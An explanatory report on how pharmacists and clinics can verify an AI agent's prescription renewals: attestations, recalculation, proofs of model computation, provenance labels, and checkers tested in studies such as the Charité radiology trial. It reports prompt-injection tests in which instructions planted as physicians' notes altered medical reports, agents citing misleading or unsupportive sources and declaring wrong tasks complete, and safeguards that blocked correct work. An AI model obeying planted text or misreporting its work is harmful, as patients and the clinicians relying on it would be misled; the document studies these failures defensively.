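The United States already has strict rules for approving one kind of prescription electronically. They cover controlled substances, which include opioids and some sleeping pills but not metformin. Medicare's drug plans generally require electronic prescriptions for these drugs, according to CMS's *Electronic Prescribing for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Program*. The current federal text, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), sets out roughly this procedure for an individual practice:

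1. An approved credential provider confirms the prescriber's identity before issuing the means to sign.
2. Two people must act to give the prescriber signing rights in the software, and one of them must check that the licence and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registration are current.
3. The prescriber or an assistant enters the prescription. The software then displays the date, patient, drug, strength, form, quantity, directions, refills and prescriber for review.
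4. While those details remain on the screen, the prescriber signs with two of three factors: something known, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a separate physical device.
5. The software digitally signs the record and archives it. Changing any of the required information after that cancels the prescription.

DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) explains that only people whose identity has been confirmed may receive credentials for signing these prescriptions, and that prescribers may not let anyone else use theirs. Elite Learning's *Colorado Physician Ebook Continuing Education*, a training text for physicians, says prescribers may not delegate the authority to issue a controlled-substance prescription. An AI agent could therefore prepare such a prescription but not issue it.

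The prescriber's approval is bound to the details on the screen, like the metformin grant. But the pharmacist may never receive the signature, because the rules let the software send a prescription without it, even if the prescriber signed with their own private key. The pharmacy's software then only has to check a field indicating that the prescriber signed, or display that field for the pharmacist to check. The pharmacy or the last network to carry the prescription signs the record on arrival, but this signature protects the record only from that point on.

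The "signed" field relies on an audit or certification of the software at both ends, before first use and then at least every two years. This may be reasonable for a closed system of inspected products. An AI agent that a clinic set up last month has no history of audits or certification, so a pharmacist would have less reason to accept a "signed" field from it without other evidence.

Prescribers also receive a monthly log of the controlled-substance prescriptions issued in their name. If they discover one they did not sign, they must report it within one business day. A prescriber can spot a false entry this way, but the prescribing software writes the log, so the log could omit a prescription, for the reasons Zhao gives.

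Pharmacists must do more than confirm that a prescription's signature is valid. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (1971), last amended in June 2026, requires a controlled-substance prescription to serve a legitimate medical purpose. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing, but the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility", and anyone who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces penalties. The details that the prescriber must review before signing do not include the purpose, so pharmacists have to judge it from evidence such as the dose, the patient's history and a call to the prescriber.

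### Where the limits are hard to apply

A limit on an agent's scope is hard to check if it depends on the agent's purpose. Suppose a clinic permits an agent to renew metformin for type 2 diabetes, and the agent renews it to help a patient lose weight. The drug, dose and signature are all in order. A purpose field would not help much, because the agent could enter "diabetes" whatever its reason. The clinic can instead set a condition that it can check against somebody else's record, such as a type 2 diabetes diagnosis that a clinician entered before the renewal. Renewing metformin for a patient without that diagnosis is then outside the agent's scope. If a patient has the diagnosis and also wants to lose weight, the renewal is within scope, and nobody needs to establish the agent's reason.

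Limits on single orders can fail when the agent sends several. If a standing grant allows 180 tablets per renewal, an agent could send four renewals in a week to four pharmacies, and each pharmacist would see a permitted order for 90 days. The grant needs a running total:

tablets already ordered in the past 90 days + tablets in this order ≤ 180

A single pharmacy can't keep that total. The e-prescribing network could if every order passed through it, or the clinic could instead issue a new single-use grant for each patient every 90 days. Without either safeguard, the pharmacist can confirm that the order is small enough but can't determine whether the agent stayed within its total. A patient may have a good reason to exceed the limit, such as having lost her tablets, and a clinician should decide whether to allow it.

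A clinic may also revoke an agent's grant after the agent sends a renewal but before the pharmacist opens it. Say the renewal leaves at 09:31, the clinic revokes the grant at 10:00, and the pharmacist opens the renewal at 15:00. The agent had permission when it acted, even though the clinic later revoked it. Whether the pharmacist should still fill the prescription depends on why the clinic revoked the grant. If a pilot had ended, there would be no reason to refuse. If somebody had stolen the agent's signing key at 08:00, every renewal since then would be suspect. A useful revocation notice therefore gives both the time of the notice and the time from which recipients should stop trusting the grant. The pharmacist also needs the sending time from the network, since an operator could backdate its own record. Even under the controlled-substance rules, a pharmacy can miss a recent revocation,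 because it may check a prescriber's certificate against a stored revocation list until that list expires.

The fourth case is a clinician who selects forty renewals and signs them all at once without reading any. If each signature covers the full details of one renewal, the clinician has given forty valid grants. But the clinic's policy requires a clinician's signature below 45 so that somebody considers whether the drug is still suitable, and an attestation that the clinician reviewed the renewal would be false. Access records might reveal this, for example if the clinician's account opened none of the forty charts. They could not prove that the clinician did review the renewals, since a person can open a chart without reading it.

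The controlled-substance rules make it harder to sign a batch of prescriptions without reading them. A prescriber can sign several prescriptions together only if they are for the same patient, and must mark each one as ready while its details are on the screen. These requirements slow the prescriber down but cannot make them pay attention. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues point out that "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from quickly acknowledging an alert to making an independent assessment, and that real oversight requires time, information and the authority to refuse.

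### Setting scope by risk

If clinicians cannot study every renewal, a clinic can have them focus on the ones most likely to do harm. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose more review when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse, and when the treatment needs more monitoring. They would not let AI independently start, stop or substantially change antimicrobials, anticoagulants, insulin, opioids, chemotherapy or immunosuppressants. The same goes for children's doses, treatment in pregnancy, and withdrawing drugs from frail older adults. Lower-risk work includes summarising a medication history and spotting a missing blood test.

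The reasoning is sound, but a list of drugs is only a rough guide to risk. Metformin isn't on the list from Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, and renewing it is routine at an eGFR of 62, but US labelling rules it out below 30. A scope based on risk therefore has to consider both the drug and facts about the patient, so it again depends on the source data. They acknowledge that the scheme could also overload pharmacists if clinics add reviews without adding staff.

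The drug list is easy for a pharmacist to apply. If the clinic published a rule that its agent may not renew warfarin, an anticoagulant, without a clinician's signature, a pharmacist could reject an unsigned warfarin renewal without checking any laboratory results.

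## Intermediate steps a recipient can accept

The metformin rule is harder to apply than a ban on unsigned warfarin renewals. Software has to find the newest creatinine result, calculate an eGFR from it and compare that with 45 to determine whether a clinician must sign. A pharmacist who accepts the renewal is also relying on those steps.

The way to check a step depends on what kind of step it is. A lookup retrieves a fact that another party holds, and that party can attest to it. A calculation turns known inputs into one correct output, so anyone can check it by rerunning the calculation or, with more effort, proving the output correct. A judgement weighs facts without a fixed rule. If a language model made the judgement, rerunning the model shows at most that it would give the same answer again.

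| Step in the metformin renewal | Kind | What the pharmacist could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the newest creatinine result | Lookup | The laboratory's signed statement |
| Confirm the existing drug and dose | Lookup | The original prescription or the dispensing record |
| Calculate the eGFR | Calculation | Rerunning the formula |
| Compare the eGFR with 45 | Calculation | Rerunning the comparison under the stated policy version |
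| Decide whether her upset stomach matters | Judgement | A clinician's attestation |
| Decide whether to continue the drug at an eGFR of 41 | Judgement | A clinician's attestation |

A clinic can sometimes replace a judgement with a lookup and a calculation. *ClinGuard* tests for "hemodynamic instability", or dangerously poor circulation, with measures such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. A clinic could likewise define "diabetes well controlled" as an HbA1c below 7.5% in the past six months. This rule is easy to check but sometimes wrong, because recent blood loss can lower HbA1c even when the diabetes hasn't improved. Clinicians still need a way to overrule the rule.

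### Lookups and signed answers

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen sets out a procedure for lookups. The agent works as a courier, collecting evidence for a high-risk action that it has no power to carry out itself:

1. The agent declares the action it wants. A gatekeeping service, called the hub, returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the attestations it requires.
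2. The agent contacts each source, such as a record system or a licence register. The source checks one condition and signs its answer together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent gives the answers to the hub, which checks the signatures against keys it already holds. It also checks that every identifier matches, that nothing has expired and that no answer is missing.
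4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the signed facts and refuses the action unless the policy permits it.
5. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow token for it, then logs the decision.

The identifier stops the agent from using an answer it got for another patient's prescription, and the expiry time stops it from using an old one. Because the policy is fixed, anyone with the same signed answers can repeat the decision later.

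Salfeld-Nebgen's clinical example is a prescription for a controlled substance. The answers come from the health record, a drug interaction service and a register of DEA licences. In plain words, the policy is:

```
permit the prescription if
    the interaction check is clear
    and the DEA licence is valid
    and the patient is at least 18
    and, for a controlled substance, the licence covers its schedule
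    and, for a transferred patient, the release of earlier records took place
```

The last condition relies on a signed receipt that the hub issued for an earlier action, so one approved action can be required before the next. US rules would still require a human prescriber to sign this prescription.

In the example, the interaction service's answer includes the request's identifier and reports no interaction, but it doesn't name the patient or the drugs. This matters to a pharmacist because if the agent left warfarin off the medication list it supplied, the service could still truthfully sign "clear". The service should therefore sign both the question and the answer, including the drug list and its source.

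Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several other limits, and each could affect the metformin renewal. The hub can confirm that the laboratory signed a result, but not that the blood was the woman's. The laboratory might post a new result eleven minutes after signing its statement, so the hub could rely on an outdated one. A short expiry time makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The hub also checks the conditions only for the action the agent declares. If the woman had asked to stop metformin and the agent declared a renewal, every check could pass. And if somebody had typed 35 instead of 45 into the policy, the hub would apply the mistaken threshold and let the renewal through at 41 without a signature.

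Refusing by default can also stop legitimate work. In bench tests of *ClinGuard*, which works on a similar principle, no transaction was approved. The test records lacked items the rules required, such as preadmission screening forms and proof of insurance coverage. The records came from research datasets, and a working clinic might have had the missing forms. But a clinic that turned on strict checks while its records were incomplete would probably send most renewals back to people.

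### Calculating the eGFR

For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012

With the newest result and an age of 68:

142 × (1.4 ÷ 0.7)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^68 × 1.012  
= 142 × 0.435 × 0.655 × 1.012  
≈ 41

Using the superseded result of 1.0 changes the second factor from 0.435 to 0.652 and raises the answer to about 61, which is above the threshold of 45 instead of below it.

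Even a formula this simple can give different results. The older result gives 61 with the woman's present age but 62 with her age when the laboratory took the blood. That difference is harmless here, but rounding could matter more. A creatinine of 1.3 gives an eGFR of 44.8. Software that rounds this to 45 before comparing would let the renewal through, while software that compares first would require a signature. The clinic's policy must therefore specify the formula, which age to use and whether to round before comparing.

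The other inputs need a source too. If the record wrongly listed the woman as male, the equation would use different constants and give about 55 for the newest result. The arithmetic would be correct, the creatinine report would be authentic, and the renewal would go out without a signature.

The pharmacist's software can rerun the formula in far less than a second. It needs the creatinine value, age, sex and policy, but the pharmacist does not have to trust the agent's arithmetic. This is the best option whenever the recipient is allowed to see the inputs, and a pharmacist dispensing metformin has a good reason to see a kidney function result.

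### Proving a calculation without rerunning it

Sometimes the recipient cannot rerun a calculation because the inputs are private, the program is secret or the computation is too large. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent can instead run approved code and submit proof that it did. The hub identifies the code by its digest and admits only the verified output.

One form of proof relies on trusted hardware, in which a protected area of a chip runs the program and signs a statement of what it ran. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this is fast, but the recipient has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that the guarantee also depends on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, such as leaks through timing.

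A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The prover rewrites the calculation as equations over whole numbers, commits to all the intermediate values and answers random challenges about them. A prover who broke an equation would almost certainly fail. The recipient learns that the equations hold but not what the private values are. For the metformin policy, the operator could prove this statement:

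*There is a creatinine report that the laboratory signed for this patient, and the formula in version 3 of the policy gives an eGFR of at least 45 from it.*

The statement has to include the laboratory's signature, since otherwise the operator could make up a creatinine value and prove that the arithmetic on it was correct. The power of −1.2 is awkward, but proof systems can handle such functions with a table of valid inputs and outputs, as Xia and colleagues explain. Creatinine values up to 20 mg/dL at two decimal places would need only about 2,000 rows.

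A proof of this kind would suit an insurer that needs to know whether a renewal met the policy but does not need the laboratory result. It would suit a pharmacist less well, because it would hide the creatinine value, which the pharmacist could use to spot a problem the policy missed.

| Method | What the recipient has to trust | What the recipient has to see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Its own software and the source of the inputs | All the inputs and the program | Trivial for an eGFR |
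| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the protected area | The output and the program's digest | Low |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the wording of the statement | The output and the proof | High for large programs |

Developers are now applying these methods to whole language models, but rerunning works badly for them. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) explains that ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software, the batch size and the order of additions. If such a difference changes one word, that changes every later word too. To rerun the model, the recipient would also need its weights and the full prompt.

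Proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) gives about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token sequence through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is about 0.02 seconds per token. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core and requires a 134.8 MiB file.

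The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. Sable's proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, whose top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A clinic would have to use that version for its patients, because a proof about it doesn't verify the original's output. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they can reveal information about the computation. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but Solberg reports that by default each proof checks only one token of the output.

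Song reduces the work by checking random samples of the computation. The default settings can accept a response in which just under half the tokens break the rule for choosing them. That may be enough to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not for a prescription, where changing one number can double the dose. Song excludes such small alterations from the design's aims. Stricter settings need more samples and more work.

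Even a complete proof of a model's computation would show only that a certain model produced a certain text from a certain prompt. If the prompt contained an incorrect creatinine of 1.0, the proof would still be valid. Song likewise says the system does not guarantee that outside tools' answers are true. For the metformin renewal, a proof could confirm that the agent ran the model version the clinic had approved, but not that the model's decision was sound.

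### Judgements

At an eGFR of 41, a clinician might continue metformin, lower the dose or stop the drug. The clinic's policy has no formula for choosing among these. The pharmacist can accept the decision because a named, licensed person is responsible for it.

That person may still have judged badly, especially after seeing the agent's suggestion. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues) cites a randomised trial in which plausible but wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though they had formal training in AI. *ClinGuard* keeps high-risk orders as drafts until a clinician signs them. Its designers concede that human review depends on the reviewer's attention and often leaves no structured record of the reasons.

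A more informative attestation would help. Zheng and colleagues would let clinicians depart from a flexible rule if the system recorded who did so and why, and would treat an unsigned or unexplained departure as a failure. Unlike "Approved", a note such as "eGFR 41, down from 62; continue for two weeks, then repeat the test" gives the pharmacist a number to compare with the laboratory's report and a plan to follow up.

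Another approach is to make the model choose from a closed list. Decision2Care, which Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested on 546 past emergency admissions, never writes its decisions as text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every option, and ordinary software applies a fixed rule, such as taking the most probable action or ordering any test that reaches 0.5. The system saves the question, the patient information the model had at that point, all the probabilities and the rule. For the metformin renewal, an entry might look like this:

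```
question    what to do about the metformin prescription
evidence    digest of the records the model read
options     renew 0.58, lower dose 0.27, ask clinician 0.11, stop 0.04
rule        take the most probable option
result      renew
```

This shows a reviewer that lowering the dose was a serious alternative, which the note "metformin continued because her diabetes is well controlled" would have left out. The reviewer can also remove a piece of evidence and ask the question again. When Bao and colleagues did this in the pancreatitis cases, removing two enzyme tests, lipase and amylase, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source changed nothing. Those tests are meant to detect pancreatitis, so the model seems to have relied on the right evidence.

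The same method helped explain the system's mistakes. Overall, 86.5% of its diagnoses were correct. Of the 269 admissions it diagnosed with high confidence, it got four wrong, and in all four its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. One ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that diagnosis, although the recorded one was pancreatitis. Without the imaging report, it reached the right diagnosis in three of the four cases.

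Drug orders leave a similar record. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, Decision2Care first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. Its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then the next choice, cefazolin. The third combination, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed. A pharmacist who saw this record would know why the order contained ciprofloxacin, a less obvious antibiotic.

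A closed list rules out invented drugs and tests, but the best option may be missing from it. If the metformin list had lacked "ask clinician", the model could not have chosen it. The probabilities may also be inaccurate. Bao and colleagues used the system's confidence only to rank cases, and say the probabilities would need testing, for example by checking whether diagnoses given a probability of 0.8 prove right 80% of the time. The operator writes the log, so the pharmacist has as much reason to doubt it as any other operator's log. Nobody has yet tried the system on current patients.

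Operators can also have a second model review the first one's decision. There is some reason to take agreement seriously. For comparison, Bao and colleagues ran another agent, MIRA-v2, five times on each case. Among the 269 cases where its answers agreed most, it made three to nine errors, depending on the language model it used. Repeated agreement therefore helps separate easy cases from doubtful ones.

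But repeated runs and second models can make the same mistake, particularly if they read the same misleading record. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, planted instructions in the data that an application used to write medical reports. Two were disguised as physicians' notes and specified the probability of Covid-19 to report. Both worked on all five models tested, from three companies, and kept working after a security redesign. These small, cheap models were writing reports rather than reviewing them, and stronger reviewers might do better, but a pharmacist should not treat a reviewing model's approval as independent evidence if it read the same note as the agent.

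*ClinGuard* uses fixed rules for its reviewer instead. People write and test the rules, and the model that proposes actions cannot change them. The software checks each proposal against a frozen copy of the patient's data and raises an alarm if the reviewer starts approving everything. The rules caught about nine in ten of the faults its developers planted. They cover only what somebody has written down, so they cannot determine what to do for this woman at an eGFR of 41. For an operator, the best use of a second model is probably to look for reasons to stop. If it disagrees with the renewal, the case can go to a clinician, but its agreement should not replace a signature that the policy requires.

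### Following each value through the system

A renewal mixes all three kinds of step, and a judgement can spoil a good lookup. The laboratory may supply 1.4 correctly, only for the language model to write 1.0 when it fills in the form. One safeguard is to attach a label to every value that records where it came from, and to have ordinary software carry the labels along. When software combines values, the result takes on all their labels:

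labels(eGFR) = labels(creatinine) ∪ labels(age) ∪ labels(sex) ∪ {formula, version 3}

The software can then enforce rules about labels. For example, it might refuse any eGFR whose creatinine label does not name the laboratory, or any dose that came from a patient's message.

Zheng and colleagues want to use a more detailed scheme from database research, which treats labels as algebra. Multiplication joins items that a result needs together, and addition joins items of which any one is enough. Suppose the renewal needs the creatinine report *c*, the patient's age and sex *p*, and a diabetes diagnosis from either of two records, *d*₁ or *d*₂:

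support for renewal = *c* × *p* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

If one clinic withdraws its diagnosis, *d*₁ becomes 0, but *d*₂ still supports the renewal. If the laboratory withdraws the creatinine report, *c* becomes 0 and so does the whole expression. The system could then find every renewal that depended on the withdrawn report.

Language models make such labels much less precise. If a model reads ten documents and writes one sentence, nobody can be sure which documents it used, so a cautious system has to give the sentence all ten labels. After a few steps, nearly everything carries nearly every label. A rule strict enough to stop planted text would then block most renewals. Zheng and colleagues propose a design in which each claim in a summary leads back to the individual records behind it, but they have not built it.

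CaMeL, a security design that Kearns describes, takes the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so retrieved text cannot add an action. It also tracks what the system may do with each value. It completed most of the non-clinical tasks it was tested on with provable security, but was somewhat less useful than an unprotected agent. The design protects well against a note containing instructions to email a patient's records to a stranger, but less well against a note that changes what the agent writes in a field it was supposed to fill in anyway.

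Kearns found that the redesign cut the success rate of attacks aimed outside the report task, such as disclosing data, from 21.7% to 2.5%. But attacks that used the clinical text fields to change the diagnosis worked in 23 of 30 attempts before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it.

Kearns proposes keeping important values away from the model. The application would write them into the report after the model had finished, replacing anything the model had put there. It would then compare the model's sentences with those values and flag any disagreement. Kearns has not tested this, but it would be simple to apply to a prescription. In the metformin renewal, ordinary software would copy the drug, strength and directions from the existing prescription and calculate the eGFR from the laboratory's report. Because the model would not supply the strength, a misleading note could not cause it to change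 1,000 mg to 2,000 mg.

The model must not choose the source either. If it can choose which creatinine report the software copies, it can choose last year's, and the value 1.0 will still be correctly labeled with the laboratory's name. A fixed query for the newest result prevents this, provided the record holder confirms that the result is current.

### The path or the conditions at the point of action

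With these tools, a clinic could record every step the agent took. Whether the pharmacist needs all of them is a matter of dispute.

Salfeld-Nebgen argues for checking only the conditions that must hold when the agent acts. Institutions have long checked human professionals this way. A pharmacist checks a physician's licence and prescription without asking in what order the physician read the chart. Checking conditions leaves the agent free to plan in any way, and a clinic can replace the model without rewriting the rules. It also spares the recipient a long log containing much irrelevant patient information.

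Zheng and colleagues want software to check every retrieval, tool call and recommendation along the way. Some harms don't show up in the final order. An agent might write a flawless prescription after making several permitted requests to different hospitals and combining the answers into a patient profile that the hospitals' rules forbid. A planted instruction or a corrupted record is also easier to stop when it enters the system than after several later steps have relied on it.

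The order of steps can also matter clinically. In suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clinicians should take blood cultures before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can keep the cultures from detecting the bacteria. But that requirement can become a condition on the antibiotic order, which cannot go out until there is a signed record that somebody collected the cultures. Salfeld-Nebgen's rule about transferred patients' records works the same way. He accepts that a prescribed workflow may be the better choice when safety depends on how the steps are done.

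The pharmacist has little need to know how the agent did its lookups and calculations, because the pharmacist can replace those steps with reliable ones. Suppose the agent opened the old creatinine result first, calculated 61, and only later found the new one. That doesn't affect this prescription if the laboratory attests that 1.4 is the newest result, the pharmacist's software calculates 41, and a clinician has signed.

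If a model judged that a patient's upset stomach was unimportant, the pharmacist cannot check that judgement by recomputing it, and needs either a clinician who will take responsibility for it or a record of the evidence and the alternatives. A specialist who receives a referral is in a better position because they will examine the patient and make a new judgement.

The clinic needs to see more of the agent's steps than the pharmacist does. If another patient's creatinine was 1.0 last year and is still 1.0 today, an agent that used last year's result would get the right eGFR by luck. Every condition would hold, and the pharmacist could safely fill the prescription. But the clinic would want to know that the agent had used the old result, because it would make the same mistake with a patient whose kidneys had got worse.

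## Whether the cited sources support the action

Suppose the metformin renewal reaches the pharmacist without a clinician's signature. It cites the newest creatinine report, with the note "kidney function permits automatic renewal". The laboratory confirms that it issued the report, and the clinic's record system shows that the agent opened it at 09:14. But the report doesn't support the renewal, because the creatinine of 1.4 gives an eGFR of 41 and the policy requires at least 45.

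| | Question about the creatinine report | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did the laboratory issue it? | Look it up, or verify its signature |
| Access | Did the agent open it before acting? | Access records from a system the operator doesn't control |
| Influence | Would the agent have acted differently without it? | Run the agent again with the report removed or changed |
| Support | Does it justify this renewal under the policy? | Compare its contents with the renewal, and look for records that conflict with it |

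A cited source can support an action without having influenced it, and the reverse can also happen. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. A model that can produce an answer without a document may write that answer first and then cite whichever document seems to match, so the citation can be correct even though the document played no part in the answer.

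Retrieving a source does not guarantee that it supports the action, though designers sometimes treat it as if it did. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a system that answers only from retrieved sources and cites them, so that every assertion has support "by construction". They have not built it, and they list citation accuracy among the open problems. The unsigned metformin renewal would meet their requirement because the agent retrieved the report and cited it.

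The evidence must also concern the exact thing the agent acts on. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that looks up one charge on a customer's account and refunds another. Even if the amounts match and the refund is proper, the agent had no evidence for it. They tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 656 cases, 98 of them about healthcare operations. The agents answered correctly in 78% to 98% of cases when asked only whether a proposed action should go ahead, but did everything right in just 31% to 61% when they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one action. Many failures came from acting too early or stopping before the investigation was complete.

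### The Charité radiology study

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested how agents handle genuine documents that contain misleading statements (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). They prepared 48 synthetic cases in German. In each, the agent had to record a finding and who had been told about it, draft the radiology contribution to a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up. For 43 of the cases, the researchers made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. Six agents each worked through all 91 variants under three safeguard settings, for a total of 1,638 runs.

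The misleading statements contained no hidden instructions. In one case, the department's own report described a collapsed lung on the right, while a transfer letter from elsewhere put it on the left. An agent that wrote "left" could cite the letter accurately. Checking for support therefore has to include the other records, since a statement can match its source and still conflict with a better one.

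In the weakest setting, the software checked only permissions, data formats and similar basics. The next setting added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited document exist, be current and belong to the right patient and examination. The strongest setting added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that read the proposed entry and every source available to the agent. It checked for overstated certainty, wrong negations, wrong timing, unresolved contradictions and missing findings. When a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

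The rules could catch some subtle mistakes. In one case, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the referring doctor. An agent using GLM-5.3 tried to add a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray, marked as already communicated. A reader might have concluded that somebody had reported the CT findings. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report was from a different examination.

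Three radiologists set the correct answers in advance, and ordinary software scored the entries. Errors that could have immediate consequences for the patient, such as recording the wrong side for a finding that needed treatment, counted as "high-severity".

| Setting | Runs with a high-severity error (95% interval) | Without misleading statement | With misleading statement | Unnecessary blocks |
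|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | No blocks |
| Rules added | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 125 of 196 |
| Rules and model checker added | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 404 of 595 |

Every case ran under all three settings, so the differences between settings are more precise than the rates, whose intervals overlap. The rules and the checker together lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points (3.0 to 9.5). Adding the checker to the rules accounted for 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The rules alone lowered the rate by 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so they may have had no effect.

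The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, both in runs with a high-severity error (135 of 162) and in runs without (507 of 612). Knowing that an agent opened the document therefore doesn't help a checker tell whether the agent made a high-severity error. Agents wrote 268 seriously wrong statements in these runs, and 156 of them (58%) cited the misleading document. The agents had mostly found the document and misjudged it, so a longer access log would not have exposed the mistake.

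In one Charité case, the outside report was correct and the agent was supposed to use it, so a clinic can't solve this by telling agents to ignore outside documents. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm before the agent closes a task. More than half of the high-severity violations (275 of 502) arose when the agent reported the task complete.

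About two thirds of the blocks stopped correct entries. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any status claim for which nobody had written a check. Agents could revise, and the proportion of tasks they completed correctly didn't fall detectably. But in the collapsed-lung case, the safeguards unnecessarily blocked one agent's summary four times. The agent asked for clarification and finished without a serious error, but never saved the summary. A high-severity error also remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, for example because the agent removed only the part the software had flagged.

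The combined estimates come from exploratory analyses. For individual agents, the intervals were too wide to show that either safeguard helped. The cases were synthetic, text-only and limited to three tasks in one simulated system, so the error rates don't apply to a working hospital. A Claude model helped draft the cases, which could have favoured Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent with the fewest high-severity errors under permissions only (7.3%, against 27.1% for GLM-5.3). No independent radiologists checked how the software scored the runs. The agents produced documentation rather than prescriptions, but a prescribing agent that read the same kind of letter would face the same problem.

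### Checking statements against records and literature

Other researchers have built checkers for clinical text in general, and most combine fixed rules with a model. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compares summaries of hospital stays with the patient's notes. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to medical questions against quotations from clinical guidelines. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the facts that a summary must contain, and several models vote on whether each one appears.

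The table gives some agreement figures as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Checker | Settled by rule or by people | Left to a model | Agreement with clinicians or annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | The three permitted verdicts | Extracting short claims, finding relevant notes, judging support | 88.8% for short claims, 92.7% for sentences |
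| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the quotation appears in the cited section | Which sentences make claims, and whether the quotations support them | Kappa of 0.86 and 0.81 with two annotators, both authors |
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Clinicians choose the facts; the majority of models decides | Whether the summary contains each fact | Kappa of 0.81 with a panel of seven physicians |

Zhang and colleagues' results show most clearly that a real quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best of the fourteen models reached 78.3%. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and quoted a passage that gave the dose but not the week. Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had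 read. When another model searched those sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. When a quotation doesn't support a claim, the model has therefore often chosen the wrong passage, but the reader still can't confirm the week from what the model supplied.

The same division appears in checks of medical literature. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) looked up every cited article number in PubMed, the US database of medical papers, and used a model to judge a sample of 200 citations against the articles' abstracts. The lookup is reliable because each number belongs to one article, but the model's judgement is harder to trust.

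Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, because it reached 92.7% agreement while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. That comparison favors VeriFact, because the higher figure is for whole sentences and the lower one is for short claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8%. They also compared VeriFact's verdicts with a settled majority view, which is easier to match than the opinion of one other clinician. When at least one of three clinicians had marked a statement "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Selecting disputed statements is bound to lower agreement, but a checker is meant to find these statements.

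Checkers raise many false alarms outside radiology too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which tested a system that checked and corrected its own answers, at most 50.6% of the claims the checker rejected were wrong. Two independent checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). The process still reduced errors, from 284 confirmed errors in the first drafts to 32 final answers (1.7%) with a genuine error.

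A checker's mistakes also distort any overall rate it reports. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), software judged that the pages cited in Google's AI answers to medical questions supported 47.1% of the statements. The researchers compared its verdicts with human judgements on 100 statements and applied a standard correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

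Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the software accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. The corrected rate was 56.7%, with an interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

### What a checker misses

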